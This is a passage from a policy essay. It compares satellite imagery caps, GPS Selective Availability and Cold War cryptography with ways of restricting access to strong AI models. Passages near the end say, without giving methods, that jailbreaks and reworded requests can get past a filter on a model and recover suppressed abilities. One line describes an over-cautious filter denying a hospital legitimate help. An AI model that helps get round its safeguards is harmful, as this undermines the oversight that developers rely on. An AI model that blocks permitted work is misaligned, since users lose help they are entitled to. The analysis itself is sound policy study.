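That changed when France launched two Pléiades satellites, in December 2011 and December 2012. They photograph at a resolution of 0.7 metres, and software resamples the images to a nominal 0.5. American companies had better cameras by then, but the cap kept them from selling most customers anything sharper than the French images. In May 2013 DigitalGlobe asked NOAA for permission to sell images at 0.25 metres. It argued that if more customers shared the cost, the intelligence agencies would pay less for the same images.

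Scott called the old cap "closing the barn door after the cows are out in the next country". He was exaggerating, because no foreign satellite on Vedda's list could match the 31-centimetre camera that DigitalGlobe was about to launch. Katie Nelson of Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite pictures, writes that NOAA moved the limit to 25 centimetres in 2014, just before that launch. The new cap was again finer than the best commercial camera. So the government loosened the rule about two years after foreign sellers had matched the blurred images allowed under the old cap, but before any had matched the sharper images from DigitalGlobe's new camera.

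### Israel's 2-metre cap

The same French satellites also passed over Israel, where a separate American cap lasted much longer.

Israel had worried about commercial satellite pictures since 1994, when an American company announced a ground station in Saudi Arabia that would have received sharp images of the whole Middle East. In June 1996 an Israeli newspaper printed a 1971 American spy photograph of the Dimona nuclear reactor, one of more than 860,000 images that Clinton had declassified. The next day Senator Jon Kyl introduced what became the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows the US government to license pictures of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources.

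Regulators took that to mean foreign sources, presumably because American companies could otherwise have set their own limit. The law therefore contains a foreign availability test, which officials had trouble applying from the start. In November 1996 NOAA considered 1 metre acceptable because it judged Russia's 2-metre film about as good as 1-metre digital pictures. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments decided that 1-metre pictures were not reliably available and limited American companies to 2 metres. In practice companies also applied the limit to Gaza and the West Bank, although the law mentions only Israel.

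| Year | Sharpest foreign pictures of Israel on sale | American cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | About 2 m, from Russia | 2 m |
| 2012 | 0.5 m, from France | 2 m |
| 2015 | 0.4 m, from South Korea, for parts of the country | 2 m |
| July 2020 | 0.4 m, from several sellers | 0.4 m |

The 0.5 and 0.4 figures are for pictures that software had sharpened. The South Korean camera, for example, really recorded 0.55 metres.

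In 2006 NOAA promised to review foreign supply at least once a year and publish its findings. Zerbini and Fradley could find only a brief mention of one review, in 2007, which changed nothing. NOAA reviewed foreign supply again in 2018 and left the cap unchanged, according to *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, the slides from an agency briefing (Brothers, 2020). By then the French satellites had photographed every part of Israel and the Palestinian territories.

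The 2020 review was more thorough. Staff counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries with cameras sharper than 2 metres, and asked 16 operators and resellers whether they would sell such pictures of Israel. Five said they would, seven said they would not, and four gave no clear answer. The staff then measured the resolution of 12 sample pictures, the sharpest of which was 0.4 metres. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* set the cap at 0.4 metres in July 2020, which allowed 25 times as many pixels over the same area.

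The cap stayed in place for about eight years after foreign sellers began offering sharper images than it allowed, but it probably gave Israel little protection in that time. A hostile government could buy the French images, and American resellers could legally sell them, because NOAA's licences bind only satellite operators. Brothers concedes that the amendment worked only while most imaging satellites were under American licence.

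The cap did affect people who relied on free pictures. Google Earth showed the ancient site at Jericho at a resolution of about 2 metres, although DigitalGlobe had probably photographed it at 0.5 metres. It showed a site in Jordan, 35 kilometres away, in much finer detail. Zerbini and Fradley add that the arrival of foreign pictures went largely unnoticed, partly because people thought the American limit was worldwide. Archaeologists could therefore miss foreign pictures that any army could have ordered.

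Foreign satellite images also have to be on sale to count under this test. Foreign states could have photographed Israel at 50 centimetres for their own use without changing what an American company was allowed to sell. In 2011 news reports suggested that Turkey's new Göktürk satellites would soon end the cap, but Turkey was building them for its armed forces. A foreign availability test for AI would likewise not count a strong model that a foreign government kept to itself.

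The 0.4-metre limit still applied in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. In Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*, Joe Morrison of the satellite company Umbra said his company applied the limit to a whole picture if even a corner showed Israel, since "there's absolutely no upside to testing the limits". He said the industry could ask NOAA to change the limit again if a foreign company began selling pictures at 0.3 metres.

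### The licence tiers of 2020

In 2020 NOAA extended the idea behind the Israel rule to every new licence. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q1 2024* (2024) sorts satellites into three tiers by who else already offers equivalent pictures. A satellite is in Tier 1 if companies outside the American licensing system, such as many foreign ones, offer them. It is in Tier 2 if only other American licensees do, and in Tier 3 if nobody else does. The comparison uses pictures that software has not sharpened.

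Only Tier 3 satellites can be subject to temporary security conditions, such as a limit on the sharpness of the images their operators sell. According to Spatial Source's *NOAA removes restrictive EO licence conditions*, these conditions last at most three years unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally requests and justifies an extension. NOAA said it did not want to restrict companies indefinitely. In a passage quoted by SpaceRef, it said it wanted to give the government time to protect itself, because new technology "is likely to spread to foreign operators". Helen Toner makes a similar argument for using a delay to prepare.

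The first conditions expired on schedule on 19 July 2023, as NOAA announced in August. NOAA removed 39 of them but, SpaceNews notes, did not say how many licences this affected. It kept its limits on certain kinds of imaging over less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface.

The most important change concerned radar satellites, which can photograph at night and through cloud. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Defense Department had insisted on capping the sharpness of radar pictures sold to anyone but the American government, because it feared they would reveal secrets about military bases. Italy had launched four radar satellites with 1-metre resolution between 2007 and 2010. As late as 2017, Vedda wrote that regulation had kept American companies out of the commercial radar market altogether. If foreign satellites could already photograph the bases at that resolution, the American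 rules added protection only against sharper pictures.

Vedda thinks American restrictions helped create the foreign competition. In 1999 Congress began treating nearly all satellite exports as weapons exports, and he says this prompted many countries to build their own satellites to avoid depending on American suppliers. As of March 2017, he listed more than 30 foreign satellites from 12 countries that had a resolution of 1 metre or better and whose pictures he expected to reach users outside the security services. The export rules probably did contribute, but countries also have military reasons to want their own satellites, and Vedda doesn't try to separate the effect of the rules from those reasons.

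The expiry date brought change where the promised annual reviews of Israel had not. Under the old rule, a restriction could change only after someone in the government established that foreigners had caught up, and for years nobody did so publicly. Under the new rule, the restriction ends unless a cabinet secretary is willing to defend it. It is less clear whether the government used the three years to make its bases harder to photograph.

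The August 2026 framework for AI instead exempts open models whether or not anyone abroad has matched them. A three-year limit would also be much too long for AI, since a model may stay at the frontier for only a few months.

### Pictures of the Middle East in 2026

Restrictions returned in 2026, and this time companies withheld whole pictures. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, began delaying its new pictures of the Gulf by four days. A week later it lengthened the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor, the other large American supplier, limited who could order new pictures or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating. Both companies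 said they made these decisions themselves, without any government order.

On 5 April Planet told its customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the wider conflict region taken from 9 March onward. Space.com reported in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this time the government had asked for the restriction. About five weeks earlier, the delay had been four days.

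Planet had restored access to its pictures of almost 800 Iranian sites by early July, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting. Limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. In November the New York Times found that the companies' restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States has no official military presence, as summarised in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described limits on Gaza and southern Lebanon.

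Planet's withdrawal followed a request from the government, one of its largest customers. The White House used the same method with GPT-5.6 Sol. The House Intelligence Committee now wants a more formal arrangement and has asked the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence to draft a plan for regulating satellite companies that hold government contracts.

Officials fear that Iran will use commercial satellite images to target American forces, a long-standing worry among people who favour controls. *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (Thompson, 2007) describes their scenario, in which Iran obtains a sharp commercial image of an American base in Qatar, identifies the command buildings and hits them with missiles.

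A two-week delay does little to prevent that attack, because buildings don't move and an attacker could use a picture from the previous year. A delay is more useful for hiding ships, aircraft and troops, which do move. Withholding pictures indefinitely also makes it harder for Iran to check whether its missiles hit anything, which may be the best military reason for doing so.

Restricting satellite imagery also makes it harder for the public to check what happens in a war. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes how pictures from Planet helped establish what happened at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, where Iran says 175 people died in a strike. A preliminary assessment found that the United States had probably carried it out. Other early pictures showed more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. Victoria Samson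 of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, told Space.com that the restriction seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

That claim depends on whether Iran could get equivalent pictures elsewhere, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. In 2001 the government could buy up one satellite's capacity, but in 2026 it would also have had to persuade sellers in France, South Korea, China and elsewhere. Experts in the New York Times report warned that the restrictions would help Chinese companies without making American forces safer. They may be right about the Chinese companies, but even if a picture is on the market, Iran can't necessarily get it within hours during a war.

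Some customers are buying their own satellites. In November Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said that several governments now want independent control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*. Japan has agreed to buy satellites from Planet, Germany is paying for a separate fleet, and the company is developing systems for Sweden. Marshall did not connect this with the withheld pictures, and defence ministries have other reasons to want their own satellites. But a government that owns its satellite need not worry that the supplier will cut it off at Washington's request.

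### How satellites differ from AI models

A rival satellite takes years to build, and outsiders usually know about it before launch. The sharper of Turkey's two Göktürk satellites launched in December 2016, about five years after newspapers began discussing the programme. In 2020 NOAA counted more than 20 foreign satellites and constellations that were planned, under construction or waiting for launch. An official deciding how long to keep a cap could look at those plans. There is no similar list for AI, where a company can train a model in private and publish its weights the day it announces the model. Developers can also save time through distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, whereas buying satellite images does not let a competitor build a better camera.

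Satellite images are also much easier to compare than AI models. When NOAA measured its samples in 2020, their resolution differed from the advertised figure by an average of 5.8 centimetres. Even so, officials disagreed in the late 1990s about whether Russian film had a resolution of 1 metre or 2. AI models can be close on one test and far apart on another, as Kimi K3 and the American models were in July. A company that wanted a restriction lifted would cite the tests with close results, and an agency that wanted to keep it would cite the tests with large gaps.

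Blurring a satellite image weakens it more reliably than filtering weakens an AI model. When DigitalGlobe sold a 50-centimetre copy of a sharper picture, the file did not contain the missing detail, so customers could not recover it. But a jailbreak can recover some of what Fable 5's filter blocks.

Foreign competition gradually weakened the cap on what companies could sell, but as far as outsiders can tell, the government's classified satellites kept their lead. In 2009 President Obama chose to buy two classified imaging satellites and two commercial ones, so he evidently expected the classified ones to do something the commercial ones could not. Commercial images were still a useful supplement. In 2002, when the next generation of spy satellites ran into trouble, the head of the CIA ordered more use of commercial images.

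Private companies make the strongest known AI models, so a cap on what they could sell would cut the income of the firms the government relies on for its own top-tier models. DigitalGlobe had a milder version of this problem. About 35 per cent of its revenue came from one intelligence agency's contract, and it still wanted to sell its sharpest images to everybody else.

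## GPS and how users removed its deliberate error

The Pentagon weakened the public version of the Global Positioning System (GPS) by adding an error, rather than by removing detail as DigitalGlobe did with the pictures it sold to the public. From 1990, GPS satellites broadcast an accurate signal with the error mixed in, and military receivers had a key to remove it. By the mid-1990s civilians could remove most of the error without the key, and in 2000 the government stopped adding it. GPS is a good test of whether a weakened public version stays weak when it contains the strong one.

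### How a receiver finds its position

GPS has at least 24 satellites, about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth. Each one broadcasts its position in orbit and the time it sent the signal. A receiver subtracts the sending time from the arrival time and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A signal that took 0.07 seconds came from about 21,000 kilometres away.

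Three such distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. But a clock that is wrong by a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres, and no cheap clock is that good. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown and uses a fourth satellite. For each satellite it has this equation:

*measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)*

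The true distance depends on the receiver's latitude, longitude and height. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find those three numbers and the clock error.

This works only because an error in the receiver's clock adds the same amount to all four measured distances. An error in one satellite's clock changes only the measured distance to that satellite, and the receiver can't distinguish that change from a real difference in position. A satellite clock that is wrong by 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) shifts the measured distance by 30 metres.

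### The error and the key

GPS satellites send a coarse signal that anyone can use and a precise one for the armed forces. The designers expected the coarse signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the precise one to about 10, according to the National Research Council's expert committee report, *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, so civilians were about to get nearly the same accuracy as the armed forces.

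In the late 1970s a report for the heads of the armed forces recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500 metres, then announced in 1983 that it would allow 100. It enforced the limit with Selective Availability, which it activated on 25 March 1990. The satellites varied their clocks slightly, in a pattern that looked random, and could also send slightly false orbital data. A military receiver with the right key could undo both changes.

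The gap in GPS accuracy between military and civilian users was mostly a matter of policy, and officials could widen, narrow or remove it from the ground. American spy satellites, by contrast, took sharper pictures than early commercial ones because they had better cameras.

### Correcting the error without the key

Someone who already knows exactly where they are can see how wrong GPS is. Differential GPS uses this fact. An operator puts a receiver at a point that surveyors have measured precisely, calculates how far away each satellite ought to be, and compares that with the distance the signal gives. The difference is the error, which the station broadcasts to everyone nearby. In this example the numbers are invented:

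| Satellite | Distance it ought to be from the station | Distance the station measures | Correction the station broadcasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 21,000,000 m | 21,000,048 m | −48 m |
| B | 22,500,000 m | 22,499,980 m | +20 m |
| C | 20,600,000 m | 20,600,007 m | −7 m |
| D | 23,100,000 m | 23,100,031 m | −31 m |

A ship 50 kilometres away measures a distance of 21,040,310 metres to satellite A. Its receiver subtracts 48 metres to get 21,040,262, corrects the other three distances in the same way, and then solves the four equations as usual. The false time is in the satellite's clock, so the ship's and the station's measurements are wrong by the same 48 metres even though they are at different distances from the satellite.

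The operator never learns the key and can't predict the next error. Differential GPS also removes much of the unintentional error, such as the delay as signals pass through the atmosphere, because signals reaching two nearby receivers cross much the same air. Civilians using corrections could therefore get a more accurate position than soldiers who had only the key. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, gives the error of differential GPS as 3 to 14 metres, against 22 metres for the military signal on the same measure. Some commercial services came close to one metre.

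The deliberate error made corrections harder to deliver. The National Research Council calculated that with the error off, a correction for a satellite's clock would stay accurate to within 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes. With it on, the error could accelerate at 8 millimetres per second squared, a normal upper value in the specifications. A correction would then drift by 20 centimetres in about seven seconds, even if the station also broadcast how fast the error was changing. Operators therefore had to send corrections almost continuously, which they could do by radio.

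Range was a greater limitation. The station and the user have to receive the same satellites, so they can't be more than about 500 to 600 kilometres apart. A missile flying at an altitude of 100 metres loses a ground transmitter's signal after about 40 kilometres. Lower radio frequencies reach further, and a network of stations that sends its corrections up to a satellite can cover a continent.

Surveyors got even greater accuracy from the public signal. They measured the radio wave that carries the code, which has a wavelength of about 20 centimetres, instead of the code itself, whose basic unit is about 300 metres long. With a second receiver for comparison, they could reach an accuracy of a few centimetres, more than a thousand times better than the Pentagon's limit.

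### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, about four months after Selective Availability began. American troops needed GPS to avoid getting lost in the desert, but the Pentagon had too few military receivers. It bought more than 10,000 civilian ones, according to the National Research Council, and some units and individual soldiers ordered their own from manufacturers.

Those receivers had no key, so the government set the error to zero. Spirent's *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post by a company that makes GPS test equipment, dates this from August 1990 to July 1991. The government did the same during the first operations in Haiti a few years later, again because its own forces lacked military GPS equipment.

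The United States switched off the deliberate error in the first war where it could have been useful, and anyone in Iraq with a civilian receiver got the accurate signal too. The Pentagon had assumed that its own people would always have the better version. The same assumption would be risky for AI, since the national security memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to catch up with what the public could already use.

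### Agencies working against each other

After the war the military turned the error back on, and other parts of the government began to remove it. The Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers set up correction stations for shipping. The Federal Aviation Administration planned the Wide Area Augmentation System, with 24 ground reference stations and satellites to broadcast the corrections to aircraft, because a pilot landing in bad weather can't rely on a position that may be 100 metres off.

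Weeden (2025), in a policy history for the Aerospace Corporation, points out that the government was in effect paying one agency to undo another's work. The Pentagon saw the aviation system as a threat to national security, and the aviation agency had to build a more complex and expensive system than it would otherwise have needed.

Pentagon officials defended Selective Availability because they thought adversaries would probably use the free public signal uncorrected, since corrections took more effort and skill. They also said that American forces could jam or destroy the correction stations in a war.

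The National Research Council committee replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a station. The equipment was small and cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit in short, faint bursts that were hard to detect. Pace and colleagues added that an enemy could put stations next to hospitals, and that some useful stations would be in neutral countries, where attacking them could widen the war.

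Neither study presented evidence that an enemy had guided a weapon with GPS corrections. Pace and colleagues estimated that such weapons could appear within 12 to 18 months once correction networks were in place. The committee may have shown only that a capable enemy could defeat the error, while the Pentagon was counting on most enemies not to try. But protection that stops only careless enemies is worth much less if the dangerous enemies are the most capable ones.

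### Two studies, two recommendations

The two 1995 studies largely agreed on the facts. The National Research Council committee called continued reliance on Selective Availability "a strategy that ultimately will fail" and pointed out that Russia's rival system, GLONASS, was broadcasting a public signal with no added error. Pace and colleagues thought Selective Availability had limited use in the long run.

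They also agreed that the weakened signal was good enough for many attacks. An error of 100 metres doesn't matter much to someone who wants to terrorise a city. Pace and colleagues found that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud about 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, but that this made no appreciable difference to their military effect. The deliberate error gave small, hardened targets real protection from cruise missiles with ordinary explosives, but it did very little to protect large or soft ones. Most of the military benefit came from having the basic signal, even with the error.

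The studies disagreed about when to end the error. The committee wanted it set to zero immediately and abolished after three years. Pace and colleagues wanted to keep it as a military option until the Pentagon had shown that it could block GPS in a war zone and Washington had consulted its allies, some of whom might prefer the error to stay on.

Supporters of the error also argued that once officials turned it off, turning it back on would be politically hard, even in a war, because civilians would depend on the accurate signal. Pace and colleagues thought the spread of corrections was making this argument moot, but the prediction held up. After the attacks of September 2001, the government repeated that it had no intention of restoring the error.

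Foreign governments also objected to the deliberate error. Lopez reported in the aviation press that a joint study by the committee's parent body and the National Academy of Public Administration had concluded that the error "sustains foreign doubts" about the American commitment to GPS. The committee thought that ending the error might discourage other countries from building their own systems.

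### Switching it off

Congressional negotiators put a clause in a defence bill that would have barred the deliberate error, called Selective Availability, after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included other ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* reprints the clause. In March 1996 President Clinton issued a national GPS policy that promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, giving the Pentagon that time to develop alternatives.

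Just after midnight in Washington on 2 May 2000, every GPS satellite stopped adding the deliberate error, four years after the US government announced that it intended to end the practice within a decade. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a set of government measurements, reports the effect at a fixed station in Kentucky. On the day before the change, 95 per cent of the station's measured positions fell within 45 metres of the true point, and on the day after, 95 per cent fell within 6.3 metres. The government compared the improvement to knowing which yard line you are on in a football stadium, rather than only whether you are on the field or in the stands.

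The station's equipment was better than most. Its receiver used two frequencies to correct for the upper atmosphere, which probably helps explain why its error was well below 100 metres even before the change. For ordinary users, *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), an official guide, gives an accuracy of 10 to 20 metres or better. Users did not have to buy new receivers.

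The timing surprised nearly everyone. In July 2000 the trade magazine Aviation Today reported theories that Clinton was trying to undercut Galileo, the satellite system Europe was planning, to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign, or to influence a conference on radio frequencies. It also suggested that a military review might have found the error no longer necessary. This last explanation fits the 1995 studies best, though it doesn't rule out the other motives.

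The Pentagon could still turn the error back on, so manufacturers had to keep correction software in their equipment and prove that it worked, with no false signal to test it against. In March 2007 a government advisory board recommended never using Selective Availability again. Its chairman, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, could not think of a scenario in which the feature would have any credibility, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

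### Denying GPS in one region

The Pentagon replaced the worldwide error with regional denial, which blocks the public signal over a war zone and leaves it accurate everywhere else. The armed forces can keep using GPS in the war zone because they have their own encrypted signal.

The satellites had been encrypting the precise signal continuously since January 1994. They sent it on two radio frequencies and the public signal on only one. The National Research Council committee wanted American forces to jam the shared frequency and navigate with the other. Corrections to the public signal would be useless to an enemy who couldn't receive it. Forces could also jam the Russian navigation system, which the deliberate error in the American signals didn't affect.

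This plan had a flaw in 1995. Most military receivers locked on to the public signal before they could find the encrypted one, so jamming the public signal could cut off American troops too. Both studies urged the Pentagon to buy receivers that could pick up the encrypted signal directly. The committee thought the technology existed and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

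Once the error was gone, civilian receivers could in theory be as accurate as military ones in normal conditions. The armed forces still had the advantage of a signal that was harder to fake and that they could use while the public one was jammed.

The change also had a drawback for civilians. Weeden writes that because the Pentagon wanted to be able to deny GPS to adversaries, it had less reason to protect the public signal against attack. A 2024 report by OpsGroup, an organisation for people who work in international aviation, found that interference with satellite navigation was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in the Middle East, around the Black Sea and near Russia. This interference was a side effect of armed conflicts, but it shows that jamming is hard to confine to a battlefield.

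The committee had hoped to forestall rival systems, but Europe, Russia and China all run global or near-global ones, Japan and India have regional ones, and many phones use several at once. As a result, the United States could no longer limit accuracy by weakening GPS alone. It isn't clear how much the deliberate error encouraged other governments to build these systems, since they had good reasons not to depend on a foreign military's satellites anyway.

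### Guarded copies and weaker models

Companies can weaken the public version of an AI model in two ways that look similar to a customer. They can put a filter on the strong model, as with Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Removing that filter could expose the strong model's abilities. Companies can also release an older or smaller model, which is weaker throughout. It may have a filter too, but removing it would not produce the stronger model's abilities.

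Selective Availability was a guard in this sense, since the accuracy was already in the signal. Users got around it with a method that didn't need the key, so they never had to break the encryption. Similarly, someone who gets past Fable's filter by rewording a request doesn't have to steal the model's weights or break into Anthropic's computers. Good protection for the secret version is therefore little evidence of how well the public version will resist such workarounds.

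Anthropic has one large advantage over the Air Force, which is that it receives every request. A GPS satellite broadcasts to everyone below it and cannot detect who is listening. Anthropic can study attempts to get round the filter, and close accounts or change the filter the same day. A jailbreak may therefore stop working after a week, whereas a correction station that worked in 1995 kept working for as long as the government added the error. The filter could still fail more than once.

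Differential GPS also depended on a surveyed point, whose position people already knew. Someone using a filtered AI model usually has nothing to compare its refusals with, and can't calculate what the unfiltered model would have written. Hacking is partly an exception, because a user can run a program to see whether it works.

A company that releases a copy with safeguards and open weights gives up most of its advantage over the Air Force, because it can't see how people use the model or repair the safeguards on copies they have already downloaded. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities before release. How well those reductions hold up depends on whether the abilities are gone or only suppressed, which outsiders may find hard to determine.

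When Fable's filter catches a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. If the filter misses a request it should catch, the customer gets the full model, and if it is too cautious, a hospital trying to repair its own software gets worse help than it paid for. Selective Availability, the deliberate error in GPS, had a similar drawback, since it misled airline pilots as much as it did enemies.

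Selling only the older model avoids the problem of a missed request, and would have left much less basis for the fear behind the June order against Fable. But the GPS story is also a warning about weaker versions. Corrections and careful measurement would have improved even a signal as coarse as the designers had expected. Users of an older AI model can connect it to tools, such as software that runs its code and reports the errors, or train it further, including by distillation from a stronger model. Toner similarly worries that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models better at hacking.

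Corrected civilian GPS ended up more accurate than the standard military signal. Similarly, an older AI model with good tools might beat a newer one without tools on narrow tasks. This is much less likely across all kinds of tasks, because GPS users had to recover only one number for each satellite, while a stronger model differs from a weaker one in far more ways.

Blocking GPS in one region has only a partial equivalent in AI. A company can refuse to serve a country or a suspicious customer, although Anthropic found in June that it couldn't quickly tell foreigners from everyone else. No one can cut off an enemy's access to a model that runs on the enemy's own computers.

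The move from accuracy to robustness is easier to copy. A government can keep a commercial model on its own machines, where no company can switch it off, and reserve enough computing power to run it in a crisis. The June 2026 memorandum already pushes agencies in this direction, and the arrangement would be useful even if the public had the same model.

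## Cryptography and how long a secret lead lasts

GPS users worked around the system's deliberate error without learning the military's key. Supporters of a classified top tier also assume that researchers working in secret stay ahead of those who publish. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, offers a way to check this, because government mathematicians have long worked on the same problems as people in universities and companies, and some of their dated secret papers have since become public.

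### Keys, product types and suites

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is a number that controls the scrambling. Designers assume that an enemy will learn the procedure, so a good cipher is safe as long as the key stays secret. An attacker can still try every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when somebody finds an attack that takes less work than trying every key.

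The NSA designs ciphers for the American government and tries to break those of other countries, so a shortcut is most useful to it while nobody else knows about it. The agency has traditionally sorted encryption products into four types:

| Type | What it may protect | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | Classified information | The NSA certifies the device |
| Type 2 | Unclassified information on national security systems | The NSA endorses the device |
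| Type 3 | Sensitive but unclassified government or business information | The device uses a published federal standard |
| Type 4 | Nothing belonging to the government | Nobody in government has evaluated it |

The NSA also has sets of cryptographic algorithms for these products. It keeps the Suite A algorithms secret, though a few of their names, such as BATON and SAVILLE, are public. Suite B, which the agency announced in 2005, was a list of published algorithms that it accepted for classified information. A Type 1 device can use algorithms from either suite.

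For decades, the government had secret ciphers in devices that only it and its approved users could buy, and everyone else used published ones. Some people propose a similar arrangement for AI.

### Public-key encryption, 1970 to 1977

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, which somebody had to deliver beforehand. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, calls handling all these keys a headache for the armed forces. He worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where in the 1960s everyone assumed that secure messages required a shared secret.

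Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from the Bell Telephone company. Its unknown author suggested that a person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, since he knew what he had added. An eavesdropper would hear only the noisy version. The scheme was impractical, but it didn't need a shared key, because the recipient took part in the scrambling. One night in bed, Ellis worked out an equivalent for written messages, and he circulated it inside the agency in January 1970. His proof used impossibly large look-up tables, so it showed that a method could exist but didn't provide a usable one.

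A colleague found a practical method. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set it out in little more than a page. The receiver picks two secret prime numbers, P and Q, and openly sends their product, N. (Neither prime may divide the other minus one.) The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With very small numbers it works like this:

1. The receiver picks 5 and 7 and sends 35.
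2. The sender's message is 2. Two to the power 35 is 34,359,738,368, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35, so the sender sends 18.
3. The receiver needs a number that leaves 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 6 (7 minus 1). The answer is 5. So the receiver raises 18 to the power 5, divides by 7 and gets a remainder of 2.
4. With the primes swapped, the number is 3, because 7 times 3 leaves 1 when divided by 4. Eighteen to the power 3, divided by 5, also leaves 2.
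5. The only number below 35 that leaves 2 both times is 2, which is the message.

An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 needs the two primes to do this. The number 35 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a product hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

Two months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). Both people scramble the message in ways that they can undo in any order. This is like posting a box with your padlock on it, getting it back with a second padlock added, and removing yours before you post it again. Williamson noted that the scheme needed three bits to be sent for every bit of message.

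He later thought of a simpler method. Two people agree openly on a base *x* and a large modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x* to the power *a* is divided by *q*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both end up with the remainder of *x* to the power *ab*, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees both of the remainders they sent but neither secret number.

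Open researchers found these methods without help from GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published what was essentially Williamson's simpler scheme. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now known as RSA. Ellis considered Cocks's version a special case of RSA and thought the differences superficial.

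GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, so its claim to have been first depends on documents it had kept secret, but the claim seems sound. The scans of the 1970 and 1973 papers that GCHQ later put online closely match the retyped copies that had circulated. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts accept the claim. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* repeats the claim, even though the piece is a tribute to Diffie, who lost priority to GCHQ.

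The secret researchers seem to have got little out of their lead. In December 1977 Ellis was still writing internally that the method had got as far as being considered for applications. That year Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented a scheme based on the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing items that add up to a given total. Ellis admits that nobody in the secret community had anticipated it, but the scheme proved weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing it.

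### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the federal Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, with a 56-bit key. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains the reasons for the cipher's design, twenty years after Coppersmith helped create it. By 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it.

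The attack compares two messages. DES mixes in the key by flipping message bits wherever the key has a 1. The attacker doesn't know which bits flip, but the same ones flip in both messages, so the difference between the messages stays the same. Each round then uses eight tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. If two inputs to a table differ in a given way, some differences between the outputs are more likely than others. In one DES table, a particular input difference can produce only 8 of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those occurs in 8 of the 32 possible input pairs. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages, traces the most likely differences through the rounds, and looks for a pair whose encrypted versions differ as predicted, which reveals information about the key.

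IBM's designers made sure that no output difference came up in more than 8 of the 32 pairs for any input difference. Each table on the attacker's path therefore cuts the chance of success by at least three quarters, and the designers arranged the tables so that any path had to pass through many. The best version of the attack that Coppersmith discusses requires the attacker to get the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

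IBM kept its reasons for the tables' design secret after discussions with the NSA. Coppersmith writes that publishing the reasons would have revealed the technique and "weaken[ed] the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed" in cryptography. Many outsiders noticed the silence and suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness.

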